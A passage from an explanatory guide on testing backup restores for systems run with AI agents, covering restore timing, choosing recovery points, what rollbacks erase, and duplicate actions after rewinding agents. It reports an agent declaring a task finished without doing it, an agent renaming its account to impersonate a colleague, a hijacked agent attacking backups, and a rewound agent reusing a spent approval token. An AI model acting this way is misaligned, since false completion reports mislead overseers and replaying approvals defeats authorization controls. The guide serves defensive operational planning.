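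The clock should start when somebody declares the emergency and stop when the restored service completes a real task, such as taking an order. Suppose the shop has a 2-terabyte database and its connection transfers 200 megabytes a second. The transfer takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. If the team also needs 40 minutes to get into the account and obtain the key, 90 minutes to rebuild the servers and 45 minutes for checks, the whole restore takes about 5 hours 42 minutes. Doubling the connection speed would shorten only the transfer, so the restore would still take about 4 hours 18 minutes and miss a four-hour target.

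The checks have to go beyond confirming that the files are intact. The shop's team might compare the number of orders with a figure recorded on the day of the backup, open a few known customers' accounts, and place a test order with payments switched off. An agent can run much of a drill, but the evidence that the restore worked should come from the restored system, not the agent's report. Jarmak recounts a case in which an agent resumed a job and found a nearly completed task list but no actual changes. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task finished without changing anything.

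How often to hold a drill depends partly on how long the copies last. Suppose the locks last 30 days, the team holds a drill every 90 days, and the backups become unreadable the day after a successful one. The last good copy expires around day 30, and the team finds out on day 90. To avoid this, the retention period has to satisfy:

retention period > time between restore tests + time to repair the backups

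A full drill every month would be a lot of work for a small team. A practical alternative is for a program to restore the newest copy every night and run a few queries on it, as Grigorev now does, and for people to hold a full drill every quarter. The nightly test reveals unreadable copies within a day. The quarterly drill reveals missing keys, outdated instructions and staff who have left. Somebody also has to notice when the nightly test stops running, or the formula won't hold on the nightly schedule.

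### Choosing the copy to go back to

An intact backup can still be the wrong one to restore, because a recent copy may contain the damage and an older one lacks legitimate work done since. Chen and colleagues, who tested backups against a hijacked agent, regard the problem of choosing which copy to restore as unresolved. Their experiments used a recovery point they already knew was good, so the successful restores don't show that anyone could have identified it.

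The date someone notices a problem is a poor guide to when it began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error in each. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. These percentages may not carry over to running infrastructure, because a Claude model did the tracing and most of the tasks involved answering questions. They still suggest looking for a recovery point well before the first visible symptom.

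Security alerts may not settle the date either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a detector that looked for unfamiliar patterns of system calls flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. One of the most selective detectors flagged only 3 of the ordinary runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. A team would find almost every date suspicious if it relied on the first detector, and might find none if it relied on the second.

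If the team can recognise the damage in a restored copy, it can find when the damage began by testing the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. With 90 nightly copies, this takes at most seven tests. It works only if the damage, once present, appears in every later copy. Seven full restores at almost six hours each would take nearly two days, so it is better to restore only the affected table, or several copies at once. Before starting, the team should extend the locks on all the candidate copies.

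Records with known contents can help reveal damage in a restored copy. A shop could keep a hundred invented orders among its real ones and check them in each nightly restore. A fault that damages many records will probably damage some of these, and the first failed check will show roughly when the damage happened. The check could easily miss a fault that affects only a few real orders.

### What a rollback erases

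In Chen and colleagues' comparison of protected and reachable backups, every successful restore lost one legitimate update, because the researchers made exactly one change after each snapshot. To see how much a restore might lose in practice, they looked at 236 ordinary runs without attacks. The median run changed one of the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions or settings, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files per run, depending on the kind of work. Restoring to the previous session would therefore often lose little, but the researchers warn against multiplying these figures to estimate the loss over a longer gap, since an agent may change the same file repeatedly.

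Waghmare and Sufi examined the loss more closely in tests that accompany their reversibility scheme. They saved a text file, let an agent edit it, sometimes added a colleague's later edit, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's work. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change. Each combination of edits and undo method gave the same result for all four test files.

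| Later edit by a colleague | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stopped; colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed; colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stopped; colleague's work kept | Stopped; colleague's work kept |

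Where a method stopped, the agent's edit stayed in the file for a person to sort out. That is slower, but nobody lost anything.

Git, the version-tracking tool, had a similar problem. Undoing an agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) normally restored everything the researchers measured. But if a colleague had made another commit since, the command to step back by one removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the undo also lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

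In a test on SQLite, a small database, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the new row was gone. A drill that only compares the restored data with the saved data would count this as a success.

A narrower method worked better when the agent had changed a value in an existing row. The researchers restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This corrected the mistake without undoing later changes to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

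Waghmare and Sufi chose these small cases to expose problems and ran the changes one after another. The tests therefore show that such losses can happen, but not how common they are. The same difficulty arises in large production databases and is probably worse there, because many people and programs write to them while the team is still working out what went wrong.

A team should save a copy of the damaged system before overwriting it, since it may hold the only record of work done after the backup. The team can then restore the backup beside the live system and bring back only the damaged records. If that isn't possible, it can restore the whole backup and re-enter the later work from the copy of the damaged system. A drill can test this by adding ten new orders after the backup and counting how many remain after the restore.

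### Actions that a restored agent repeats

Restoring a backup can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

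Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are records of the agent's conversation and progress, so that a user can rewind after an error. The restored agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions.

Conventional software guards against duplicate actions by giving each request a unique reference. If a payment program crashes and repeats a request, the bank recognises the reference and ignores the duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this safeguard relies on the program repeating the request exactly, while a language model writes it afresh. An agent that has paid Bob $500 and then returns to an earlier checkpoint may create a new reference, and the bank will pay Bob again.

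Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected any payment reference it had already seen. They set the checkpoint just before the payment. All 10 restored runs paid twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the test was small and used one model and a deliberately awkward checkpoint, so it doesn't show how often agents in general would pay twice. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once.

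Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval that has already been used. In another scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and gives the agent a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and directs it to delete a different customer's data. When the simulated approval service checked only the token's signature, it accepted the used token on both attempts. When it kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

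This matters for dual authorization because the approval service's records may be part of the restore. If the restore returns the list of used approvals to its state last Tuesday, every approval used since then may become valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of this fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, where a single-use token reappeared after a restore. The simplest remedy is to cancel every outstanding approval before the restored service reopens. Keeping a register of used approvals outside the restored system, like the register of erasure requests, would also work.

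Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded answer without acting again. If the purpose differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, the program blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested the program, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be manipulated. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), sets out machine-checked rules for how an agent should resume, measures five frameworks and three storage systems against them, and offers a fix.

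A cruder option is to stop and ask a person. In a demonstration by Jarmak, a worker program crashed after requesting a change to an outside system but before recording that the change was done. A simple recovery routine sent the request again and reported success. A more careful one marked the action as unresolved and waited for somebody to check. The wait seems well worth it for a payment or a deletion.

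Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not fix it, even if its actions had no outside effects. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. After a real incident, a team should keep agents and scheduled jobs switched off until it has found the cause and compared its restored records with those of its bank, email provider and other outside services.

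### How often backups are attacked and restores fail

Most of the recent figures on backup failure come from companies that sell backup or security products, even when a separate research firm asked the questions. These figures concern ransomware, not automated agents, and rely on what managers remember and are willing to admit.

Attackers have a reason to target backups because a victim who can't restore is under more pressure to pay, as Adam explains in *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*. Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust* reports that 96% of organisations hit by ransomware in the previous two years said attackers had targeted their backup data at least once. The Enterprise Strategy Group conducted that survey for Object First, which sells immutable backup storage. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many backups the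 attackers destroyed.

The largest of the recent surveys is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed managers at 2,158 organisations in 17 countries for Sophos, a security company. All the organisations had been ransomware victims in the previous year, and attackers had encrypted data at 1,214 of them. Of those 1,214, 66% used backups to recover, 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and 2% recovered nothing. The first two figures add up to 114%, but only 98% recovered any data, so at least 16% must have both used backups and paid. Some may have paid to stop criminals publishing stolen data, but others probably found that their backups were incomplete or too slow.

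Surveys of how much data victims recovered show worse results, and their figures differ. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) found that 28% of ransomware victims recovered all the affected data and 44% recovered less than three-quarters of it. Veeam sells backup software, and it surveyed more than 900 senior managers, including some whose organisations had not been attacked, according to StorageNewsletter's *Veeam Report Reveals a Market-Wide Shift From Recovery Confidence to Proven Data*. Object First (2026) commissioned the analyst firm Omdia to survey 700 people at North American and European organisations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees. Only 39% of the victims recovered at least three-quarters of their data, compared with about 56% implied by Veeam's figures. The software company OpenText surveyed nearly 1,800 managers and found that only 15% of those attacked had fully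 recovered, according to BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low*.

These gaps are too wide to support a single failure rate. The samples differ in size and country, and "fully recovered" could mean every file or only the important ones. The surveys also don't separate backups that attackers destroyed from intact backups that couldn't be restored, so an organisation can't use them to decide whether to work first on locking its backups or on practising restores.

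The evidence that people test too little is somewhat firmer, because respondents have less reason to exaggerate their own neglect. Databarracks' *Data Health Check 2026* (2026) found that 51% of British organisations had tested recovery from backups in the past year, and 35% had tested recovery from a cyber attack. In their latest test or incident, 27% took longer than their target. Of those "very confident" that they could respond to ransomware, only 43% had tested recovery from an attack that year. Databarracks sells recovery services. About 40% of the 500 IT decision-makers it surveyed were in technology companies, so other sectors may do worse.

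### A drill for one day

Three people can run all these tests in a day. The plan below is for the online shop, with its 2-terabyte database. The day before, the team creates the disposable copies and services, locks the copies for two days, and opens an empty cloud account with a spending limit and no connection to production. One person runs the refusal tests. Another leads the restore, and should not be the person who wrote the instructions. The third keeps time, records the results and can stop the drill if anything touches a live system.

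| Time | Task | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Update the access map, forwards from each principal and backwards from each copy | No one principal can destroy every copy |
| 10:30 | Run the refusal tests with the real credentials | Every row gives the required result and the locked test copies still exist |
| 11:30 | Pick a backup at random, declare production, company email and the staff sign-in system unavailable, and start the clock | The team opens the protected tier and obtains the key with only its paper instructions and break-glass access |
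| 12:10 | Start the transfer, rebuild the servers in the meantime, and have lunch | The data arrives and the servers start |
| 15:00 | Check the invented orders, count the real ones and place a test order | The shop works, and the total time is within the target |
| 15:45 | List what the restore would lose or repeat, and present a used approval to the restored approval service | The team can account for later orders and payments, and the service rejects the approval |
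| 16:30 | Delete the restored data, revoke the temporary credentials and write down every failure | Each failure has a named owner and a date for repair |

The team deletes the restored data because it contains real customers' details in an account with fewer safeguards than production.

If the database is too large to restore in an afternoon, the team can restore one critical service and leave the full restore for a weekend. Picking a copy at random matters because people naturally choose last night's backup, the one most likely to work. Over a year, the drills should include the oldest locked copy and the offline copy.

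The first drill will probably run late or stop altogether. If the team can't find the key by 12:30, it should record that as the result, end the timed test, and use the normal route to the key so it can still try the remaining steps. Once somebody has fixed a fault, the team should repeat the failed test that week, because the next full drill may be three months away.
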